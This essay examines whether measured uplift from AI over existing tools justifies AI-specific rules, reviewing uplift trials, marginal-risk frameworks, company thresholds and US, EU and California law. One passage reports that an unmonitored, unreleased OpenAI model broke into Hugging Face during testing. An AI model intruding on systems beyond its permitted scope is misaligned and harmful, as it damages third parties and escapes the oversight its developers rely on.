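# Measuring what AI adds to existing tools as grounds for AI-specific rules

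## What marginal uplift is and which rules it is meant to justify

Harm-based law forbids or compensates a harm whatever tool caused it. Fraud law, for example, covers a forged letter, a phone call from a pretend bank clerk and an email that a chatbot wrote. An AI-specific rule applies because somebody used, supplied or developed AI. One example is a duty on AI developers to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

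Harm-based law already covers fraud, hacking and harassment, so anyone who proposes an AI-specific rule should explain why it is needed. Such a rule often binds people who have hurt nobody, and it can burden users who only want help with a spreadsheet. In the position paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) discuss open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer can neither withdraw nor monitor them. They argue that governments should impose heavy compliance burdens on the developers of these models only if they can justify the damage this would do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider the broader objection that people can use AI, like electricity, in countless ways that its makers can neither foresee nor answer for. They accept the worry but reply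 that tort and criminal law have always had to settle which consequences count. They think limits on developers may be especially warranted where a single event can do large-scale harm and no company further down the chain could be held responsible instead.

The narrower justification at issue here is that AI adds something to existing tools. If a would-be attacker learns nothing from a chatbot beyond what a search engine would have turned up, a rule on chatbots prevents very little.

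### The terms

Marginal uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. The baseline is the situation researchers compare AI with, and the choice of baseline is disputed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have used human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Researchers often express uplift as a risk ratio, which is the success rate of the group with AI divided by that of the group without it. "Risk" here is a term from medical statistics and means only the chance of the event under study.

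Marginal risk, unlike marginal uplift, is the expected harm that AI adds to what would occur without it, after allowing for defences. Absolute risk is the total expected harm, including harm that would occur without AI. AI can make people much better at a task while marginal risk stays at zero, if nobody with bad intentions attempts the task or if existing defences stop all the extra attempts.

Published work defines uplift in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how four organisations use the term. RAND, a US research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) focuses on bad actors using AI for harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does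 not define a method. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does it means the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, so its uplift figures are not directly comparable with RAND's.

The same result can look large in relative terms and small in absolute terms. Suppose 1,000 beginners try a difficult task using a search engine, and one succeeds. Another 1,000 try it using both a search engine and a chatbot, and five succeed. The second group is five times as likely to succeed (a risk ratio of 5), but its success rate is only 0.4 percentage points higher. Koessler and colleagues want marginal risk expressed in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

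### From a success rate to expected harm

Even an absolute difference in success rates is not yet a quantity of harm. The link between them is a short multiplication:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) treats this as the standard model and applies it to terrorism. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related model for cyberattacks, splitting the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. It first estimates a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI, then considers how AI changes the factors.

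With the invented figures, if 500 criminals a year attempt the task and each success costs the victims $20,000, the expected harm without AI is 500 × 0.001 × $20,000, or $10,000 a year. With AI it is $50,000, which is the absolute risk. The marginal risk is the difference, $40,000 a year, which is less than the cost of employing one inspector. If each success cost $1 billion instead, the same trial result would give a marginal risk of $2 billion a year.

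A trial of users measures mostly the middle factor, the chance of success. Researchers give AI to one group and the baseline tools to another, then count who completes the task. They do not observe how many people would try it outside the laboratory. AI may well change that number, because people who had dismissed a task as infeasible can decide to try it once it looks feasible. If attempts in the invented example doubled to 1,000, the expected number of successes would rise tenfold, from one every two years to five a year, even though the risk ratio is 5. The trial also does not measure harm per success, and it usually leaves out the filters, bank checks and police work that an actual criminal would face.

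The size of this gap is easiest to see in a worked case. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, supposes that a trial finds a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science graduates who can make a certain class of virus in a laboratory. It supposes too that expert judges find AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. To get from there to deaths per year, Righetti needs six quantities:

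- how many people there are with each kind of training
- what share of them could do the laboratory work
- what share the authorities would still catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people would then die

The trial bears directly only on the laboratory work in the list. For the other quantities, Righetti draws on case studies, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and forecasts. One input is that AI would double the share of graduates who try, which no trial with volunteers could observe. In the resulting model, AI raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The 90% range around the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five expert forecasters,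 who supplied their own inputs, estimated a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

A trial result can be reliable even when the estimate of harm based on it is very rough. Trials are still useful, but finding that AI gives users uplift is separate from finding that it adds risk, which requires evidence that no trial of users supplies.

### What a full case for marginal risk contains

Kapoor and colleagues tried to set out everything that such a case requires for open-weight models, at a time when the US Department of Commerce was preparing a report to the President on these models. Their six-step framework adapts the threat modelling used in computer security.

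1. Threat. The analyst names the misuse and the people behind it, because a lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
2. Existing risk. The analyst describes how much of this harm already occurs without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences. These may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like criminal penalties.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Against that background the analyst can tell whether the model only duplicates a danger, for instance by repeating what is on Wikipedia, or adds one that present defences would miss. The comparison may also be with a closed model, one that the developer keeps on its own servers, and here Kapoor and colleagues warn against taking for granted that the developer's safeguards work.
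5. Ease of defence. Defenders adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models, and the estimate should anticipate that.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models improve or how readily criminals take up new tools.

They then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse, graded it on every step as clear, partial or absent, and found six of the seven incomplete. They graded Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient) as clear on the threat and partial on existing risk and ease of defence. But the paper did not analyse how well the protections in email services and operating systems work, or whether a model could help anyone get past them. It also left its assumptions unstated, although a sceptic could say that writing the email was already cheap. Musser's 2023 paper on disinformation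 was also incomplete. It showed that models cut the cost of writing propaganda, but did not estimate the cost of running the accounts that spread it and keeping them clear of moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably the larger expense.

The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), examined computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They estimated how common it was on the forums they examined (photorealistic examples were under 1% of the total), described the legal and technical defences, and explained what the new material would add, including extra work for police and moderators who look for real victims.

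Kapoor and colleagues note that the incomplete studies behind their "six of seven" figure are not necessarily flawed; they just do not, alone, show an increase in risk. They included studies whether or not these compared open models with anything else, so some of the six were marked down for omitting a comparison they were never designed to make. One study per misuse is also a small sample, and they graded the studies themselves. Several of them worked for organisations with a stake in open models, among them Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Their ratings did not always favour those models, though. As of early 2024 they rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual imagery of a real person made or shared without consent, including altered and synthetic images. The gap they found has lasted,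 since the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported in November 2026 that most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against baselines.

The paper lists three limits of its framework. First, it provides no way to weigh the benefits of an open release against its marginal risk, or to count what society loses when a developer holds a model back, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release. Second, it covers known risks and does not help with those nobody has thought of. Third, it can show that model developers and social media platforms should act together, but it cannot make them do so. The 2026 framework adds that a comparison made on the day of release does not settle how much harm will follow, because other people can train an open-weight model further and weaken its protections.

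For a lawmaker, the most important omission is the trade-off between benefits and risk. Even a complete finding of marginal risk shows only that a rule would have something to prevent. It does not show whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which depend heavily on the kind of rule.

### Four kinds of AI-specific rule

An offence defined by reference to AI output punishes the person who does the harm, as fraud law does, and only that reference makes it AI-specific. Kapoor and colleagues pointed in 2024 to several bills and proposals, one of them in Illinois, to penalise the making and sharing of digitally altered non-consensual intimate images, and they doubted how far such laws would reach into anonymous or encrypted channels. An offence that covered every altered image, including those made by hand in Photoshop, would hardly be AI-specific. Here, a legislature mainly needs to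 know whether existing offences already cover the conduct, which an uplift trial cannot show.

A duty on tools or platforms falls on the businesses between the model and the victim, such as image apps, sites that host models and social networks. US, Chinese and G7 proposals in 2023 included watermarking, which puts a detectable mark in AI output. Kapoor and colleagues objected that developers of open-weight models could not comply if such a rule made them responsible for whatever others later did with the model. They preferred action further downstream. For NCII, they thought it was feasible to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to producing it, but not to stop the spread of general image models. Arguments over this kind of duty therefore depend largely on the fifth step, ease of defence.

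Evidence of uplift matters most for justifying duties on model developers, because these duties can bind a company that is several steps away from any harm. Legislatures do not always use such evidence to decide when the duties apply. The EU's AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, places stricter requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). They consider the amount of computation a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that regulators can measure early and easily.

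A duty to test or report produces information without restricting the product. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, combines reporting duties with a requirement that large developers write, publish and carry out a safety framework, according to CalMatters. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists the reporting requirements: a public transparency report before a new model is released, regular summaries to the state's emergency services office of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and a channel for reporting safety incidents. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These duties can produce some of the measurements needed to justify stricter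 rules.

SB 53 also contains a rough uplift test. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes, among other things, expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons. But the statute, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, excludes the risk from information that a model gives if the public can get much the same information from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose AI model. The exclusion covers information that is also in a textbook, but not information that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot. The legislature has therefore chosen a baseline that leaves out other foundation models. The exclusion is also a cruder test than uplift because it considers only whether the information is available elsewhere, and a beginner may do far better with a patient tutor than with a textbook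 that contains every fact the tutor knows.

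## The view that existing law is enough until AI is shown to add risk

*Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argues that governments should depart from the existing regulatory regime only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. Martin Casado is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with holdings in AI companies. AI-specific rules could lower the value of those holdings, though this does not settle whether his argument is right.

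Every computer system, including AI, already falls under policies that governments have worked out over decades. Some additions to these policies worked, but others, such as attempts to put backdoors (hidden means of access) in phones, failed and may have weakened security. Casado attributes the difference to whether a technology has brought a new class of risk, as the internet did with worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. Until research shows a comparable risk from AI, Casado argues, new rules will direct effort at the wrong problems and hold back benefits such as cars that drive more safely than people do. In late 2024 Casado thought the discussion of AI's marginal risk still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals.

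Casado uses "marginal risk" only for a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy", not for all the expected harm that AI adds. If AI doubled the losses from ordinary fraud, that would be a large marginal risk in the usual sense but perhaps none in Casado's, because courts already know what fraud is. Much of the dispute over existing law is about whether a large increase in an old harm can justify a new rule.

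The essay is also less strict than its thesis. Casado approves of the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force, extending lawful interception to computer systems and, more cautiously, export controls on chips, all of which responded to a particular technology. There was also somewhat more evidence on AI than Casado suggested. Some months earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had rated the marginal risk of open-weight models for NCII as considerable.

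### Laws about conduct

The best reason to start from existing law is that a victim's loss does not depend on the tool. Someone who loses their savings to a cloned voice is no worse off than someone who loses them to a human mimic, and a statute on cloned voices would not help the second victim. Lawyers call the preference for rules that apply regardless of the tool "technology neutrality". A neutral rule also covers tools invented after the legislature passed it.

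Existing law has already been applied to AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone networks, ruled that a 1991 statute on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for faking the caller ID. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted the same consultant of state criminal charges, so not every existing law that was applied led to a penalty. A new offence might not have changed that, since prosecutors would still have had to convince a jury.

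Neutral laws of this kind mostly concern the person who does the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and tests. Defenders of existing law reply that liability already gives developers a reason to take care, but this is true only where a victim can trace the harm to a developer and the developer can pay for it.

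### The law of the horse

Lawyers had this argument about the internet in the 1990s. Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals court judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". Many cases concern people who buy horses or are kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn contract and tort law badly. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) argues that lawmakers should get the general law right and then apply it to computer networks.

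Easterbrook expected his own knowledge of computer networks to be out of date within five years, if not five months, and he thought legislative error was a danger, "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward." He argued that courts had not even settled when a researcher may photocopy a journal article, although everyone understood photocopiers, so they were unlikely to write good rules for a technology that changed every year.

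A current example is the EU AI Act's training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In October 2026, when a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that the same number would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His post is reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Computation gets cheaper while the number in the statute stays the same, so a threshold that covers a handful of companies one year covers many more a few years later. A legislature can let a regulator update the number, but the regulator then has to keep revising it as computation gets cheaper.

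Easterbrook wanted clearer copyright rules and new property rights in internet domain names, so that people could strike their own bargains. But he rejected the idea that cheaper wrongdoing needs different law. Cheaper copying might tempt more people to infringe copyright, and the government might then need more prosecutors, but "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance".

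Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that old rules often rely on facts about the physical world that nobody had to write down. His example was the ban on selling pornography to children, which works tolerably well in a shop because the seller can see that the customer is a child. On the internet of 1999, website operators could not tell, so the same law achieved far less. Lessig concluded that law is one of four things that regulate behaviour, along with social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning how the physical world or a piece of software is built. If the architecture changes and a legislature leaves its statutes alone, it has still allowed the amount of regulation to change.

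Lessig's example of spam directly addresses Easterbrook's point about cost. A list of ten million email addresses cost $100, or a thousandth of a cent per address, so a sender could profit even if very few people responded. Hiring more prosecutors is a sensible answer to a modest rise in offences, but a poor one when each extra message costs the sender almost nothing and each prosecution costs the state thousands of dollars. Lessig suggested two remedies that would raise the sender's costs, centuries-old trespass law and a new requirement to label spam.

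Lessig has the stronger argument on this point. If the cost of committing an offence falls far enough, a law can become ineffective even though it still describes the offence accurately. But whether AI has caused such a fall for a given crime is an empirical question, and Lessig gives no reason to assume it has. He was also wary of rules about how technology is built. For example, if a government encouraged digital identity certificates to keep children off adult sites, and the certificates also recorded citizenship or residence, the government could use them to control much else.

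Gilad Abiri, a law professor, starts from a premise close to Casado's but reaches a different conclusion. In *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), Abiri regards generative AI as the next step after search engines and social media, and thinks the novel risk regulation in the EU's AI Act fits it badly. But governments left search engines and social media largely unregulated for decades, which Abiri considers a mistake. If Abiri is right, treating AI like its predecessors would repeat that mistake. The existing-law view depends on existing law being reasonably good, which Casado asserts more than demonstrates.

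### Washington in 2026

The US government has moved towards this view without quite adopting it. Peter Salib, a law professor sceptical of most AI regulation, recounts in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) that President Trump rescinded the previous administration's order on AI soon after taking office, and that Vice President Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Salib objected that this would leave the country with no law aimed at AI disasters. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

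States were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them against it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reports that the White House offered to support federal online safety laws, including age verification, if Congress agreed to preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would suspend state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft also requires audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Someone who thought existing law was enough would not ask for those audits. People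 who oppose state AI laws often object to having fifty different sets of rules, which is different from believing that existing law is enough.

Sacks comes closer to the pure position. He chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's lead official on AI until March 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies they were free to slow down, and that product liability and market pressure already discipline them without an approval process. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which makes the maker of a defective product pay for the damage even if it was not careless. The EU had to change its law to do this, but the change covers software in general and so fits technology neutrality fairly well.

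### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Casado raised this worry in 2024, and Sacks made it his main objection to the plan that Amodei published on 30 November 2026. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the plan asks Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Sacks called this obvious "regulatory capture" and wrote that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that the rules do "not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

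The economic argument is sound but limited. If audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year whatever the size of the company, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20%. The large developer may therefore gain from a rule it dislikes if the rule keeps competitors out.

The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. Salib points out that SB 1047, the California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, both applied only to developers that spent over $100 million on training. The start-up in the example would pay nothing. Salib adds that any fine or compliance cost burdens small firms more than large ones, so the same objection would rule out nearly every law. Sacks's point about fixed thresholds is a fair answer to the argument from exemptions, but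 it supports adjusting the threshold over time more than it supports having none. Exemptions also have a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and customise.

Some critics accept the charge of capture and still want regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf still describes an unregulated race as the worst available option, and objects mainly to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026) makes a similar argument in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. Sacks has interests as well. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a watchdog group, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive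 AI investments. Capture is a good reason to examine who drafted a rule and whom it exempts, but it has no bearing on how much harm AI adds.

### Resilience as the alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more developed alternative to controls on developers in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they rely on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would place the main defences in email filters, browsers and operating systems. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies because this concentrates power and fails badly once a single company leaks a model or makes a mistake.

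Narayanan and Kapoor's position overlaps with Casado's but differs over timing. Better email filters are worth having whether or not AI has made fraud worse, so a government need not measure AI's effect before paying for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, which are light AI-specific rules, to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Their argument is weakest for harms from which recovery is slow or impossible, such as a large epidemic.

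### GPT-2 and the election deepfakes

Casado gave GPT-2 as one example of a fear that had not come true. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November. Casado said that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with minimal effects on the threat landscape.

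OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 has turned out to be wrong, but that one case is a poor guide to later models because it doesn't show how often such warnings are wrong. By late 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Neither report includes a measurement of harm. Sacks, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, said of such fears that "this is becoming a panic". But GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, and its harmlessness doesn't show that a system that finds weaknesses in encryption is harmless too.

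The election example is stronger. Casado wrote that nobody had produced a meaningful case of deepfakes skewing the 2024 presidential election. The same month, Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone. For the deceptive ones, they judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. This is an argument about marginal risk in the proper sense, since it compares AI with the alternatives. It covers cases that journalists had noticed and recorded, so it would miss deception that succeeded without being noticed. Nor can anybody observe how an election would have gone without a given fake. The New Hampshire calls, still the best-known American case, reached voters in one state's primary.

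### Who holds the evidence

The most serious reply to this view is that it places the burden of proof on people who lack access to the evidence. Casado wants thorough research on marginal risk before governments act, but outsiders can study only the models they can use. They need the developer's permission to run a trial of an unreleased model, and they cannot count how many customers ask a model on the developer's servers for help with a crime. The public learned of the encryption attack because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Independent evaluators could narrow this gap in access, but Constantin reports that Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, one of the best-known evaluators. Critics of the view add that waiting for proof can delay action until after the damage, but more time would not solve the problem of access.

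Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that whoever wants to restrict other people normally has to justify it, and that companies in every industry know things legislators do not. Anyone can study an open-weight model, and harm tends to show up in public. If AI were multiplying fraud, banks and police would see the losses without needing access to an AI lab. But loss statistics record the total, which is closer to absolute risk, and rarely show what share AI added.

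A legislature can still reasonably demand evidence of added risk before it bans a model or requires a licence. But the same demand is circular when applied to an AI-specific duty to test models and report the results, because that duty would produce some of the evidence its opponents ask for.

Legislators can also write the comparison with existing tools into the rule, as California did in SB 53. Salib notes that the sponsors of the earlier SB 1047 added a similar exclusion for information otherwise available online. Under such a clause, the comparison takes place in a lawsuit after a disaster, when a court can order the company to hand over its records.

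## The view that rules should follow measured uplift

A legislature can also pass a rule before the evidence exists and specify what evidence would bring it into force. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can then settle in advance what to do if a good study finds that AI helps beginners make weapons.

In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited the California governor's decision, seventeen researchers, most of them computer scientists at US universities, argued for something like this view. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) recommended that researchers study the marginal risk of each misuse, from scams to biological weapons, by comparing AI with existing technology such as search engines. It then called for a "blueprint" matching conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. If policymakers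 pursued "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Bommasani and colleagues' paper alongside Casado's essay, but they ask for less than he does. Casado's condition applies to any departure from the existing regime, while their high standard applies only to rules that commit a government heavily. In the meantime they favoured more transparency from developers and a system for reporting misuse, since both would produce evidence.

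The paper did not define "highly committal" or "high evidentiary standard". It expected a series of meetings to produce the blueprint, but set no deadline and named no agency to decide whether a condition had been met. In July 2025 the same seventeen people, with three others, proposed more definite measures: incentives to test models before release, wider public disclosure, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. They still considered it an open question what evidence would credibly show that leading models add to the risk of biological weapons.

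### If-then commitments

The newsletter Transformer pointed out that the blueprint closely resembled an existing idea, the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes this as a commitment that if an AI model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. A later paper by Karnofsky (2024) adds that the developer will delay release if necessary.

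Suppose one senator expects that no chatbot will be able to coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work before 2040, and another expects it next year. They will not agree on a ban, but both could vote for a rule that requires strong filters once a controlled trial shows the ability. If the first senator is right, the rule adds little expense beyond the trials. If the second is right, the filter requirement takes effect when a trial shows the ability, without two more years of debate in Congress.

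This approach assumes that the trial will detect the capability soon after it appears and that the filters will be ready by then.

### How developers word their thresholds

AI companies adopted if-then rules before governments did, in voluntary documents called safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, says these frameworks suit risks that meet four conditions. AI must create "heightened marginal risk" compared with existing tools, and the harm must be severe and large in scale, follow a credible path, and be either immediate or potentially irreversible. The severity condition excludes most fraud and NCII, however much AI adds to them, so company thresholds mainly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

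*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) collects the wording that several companies used as of October 2025. Its quotations from Meta, Amazon and Microsoft appear below, with the biological and chemical thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective from July 2026).

| Company and date | Wording of the test | Compared with |
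|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | every alternative, since the scenario must depend on "this particular model" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "material 'uplift'" | other public research and existing tools |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "marginal capability uplift" | other tools and information, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic training who want to create known threats | tools available in 2021 |
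| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | not stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026, novel weapons | ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | for example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Meta's test is the hardest to meet. If two companies release equally capable models, neither model uniquely enables anything, and each company can conclude that its own is below the critical threshold even though the two models together have made an attack much easier. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice. OpenAI's fixed date avoids this problem, because a rival's release does not change what was available in 2021. Google DeepMind instead made its comparison when deciding on security. As of September 2025, it might relax the security around a model that was not meaningfully more capable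 than public models with weaker protection.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons differs in kind from the others because it concerns whether a well-funded team could do without one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A trial with student volunteers would provide almost no evidence about that.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks specifies neither a group of users nor a baseline year. A model meets it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the attacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, called this "pretty vague" and objected that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automated anything. The objection is fair, because a model that automates very little can still give people a great deal of uplift.

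Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. At the next level, "Critical", it must also have safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra, which it thought might be Critical for cyberattacks. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

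The pause is good evidence that the commitment had some force, but OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. That may well be right, but a company that can revise a rule when its condition is met has promised less than the rule's if-then form suggests.

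Constantin also describes how one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model, and its chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any safeguard that depends on an estimate of capability fails when the estimate is too low. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computation they require.

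### The marginal test in government documents

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, published a report to the President, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA considered the risks and benefits that open weights add compared with closed models and other technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It therefore advised the government to keep collecting and evaluating evidence and to be ready to act on it, including by restricting access to models if necessary. The NTIA went further than Kapoor and colleagues by including benefits in the comparison, but it did not set the level of marginal risk at which the government should act.

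The EU applies its conditions in stages. The AI Act's training threshold identifies the models that need closer attention, and since August 2025 their providers have had to evaluate them for systemic risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, then calls for more extensive evaluation depending on the results of lighter tests. The Code's description of the risks covers uplift. For cyberattacks, it lists "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", a phrase that OpenAI repeats in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. The phrase describes marginal risk because it implies a comparison with earlier barriers, but it doesn't specify a baseline date or an amount.

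California's governor commissioned a group of experts to advise on AI after he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took a broad view of evidence, including modelling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as well as observed harm. On that view, Righetti's estimate of deaths from epidemics would count as evidence even though it rests partly on forecasts. Casado would presumably call much of it hypothetical.

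Besides its exclusion for publicly available information, SB 53, which California enacted later in 2025, has a second, looser marginal test. Its main definition counts a risk as catastrophic if the model would "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Both tests limit which dangers a developer has to consider, but neither triggers a safeguard.

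SB 53 takes its if-then rules from the companies. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that sets out how it assesses capability thresholds and how it will respond when a model reaches them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Enforcing a company's own framework avoids putting fixed numbers in statutes, which Easterbrook and Sacks would worry about, but it also gives the company a reason to write its thresholds loosely.

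The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 set a far more demanding test for the strongest measure, blocking a model. The government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would have needed no licence, and the draft would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

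Blocking a model is one of the strongest measures in AI policy, so a court hearing and a high standard of proof are defensible. The "imminent" requirement is harder to defend, because even a sound user trial cannot show that anyone is about to attempt an attack. To prove imminence, the government would presumably need evidence of attempts, and by the time it had that, the police could arrest the people involved under existing law. The power to block a model is most useful earlier, when the capability is clear but the attacker is still unknown.

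### How much uplift is "significant"?

The main objection to this approach is that its thresholds are vague. In the invented trial from earlier, the risk ratio was 5 but the success rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points, and none of the wordings in the table makes clear whether that is "material uplift". Two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same result, and a company with a release date to meet has a reason to conclude that the uplift is not material.

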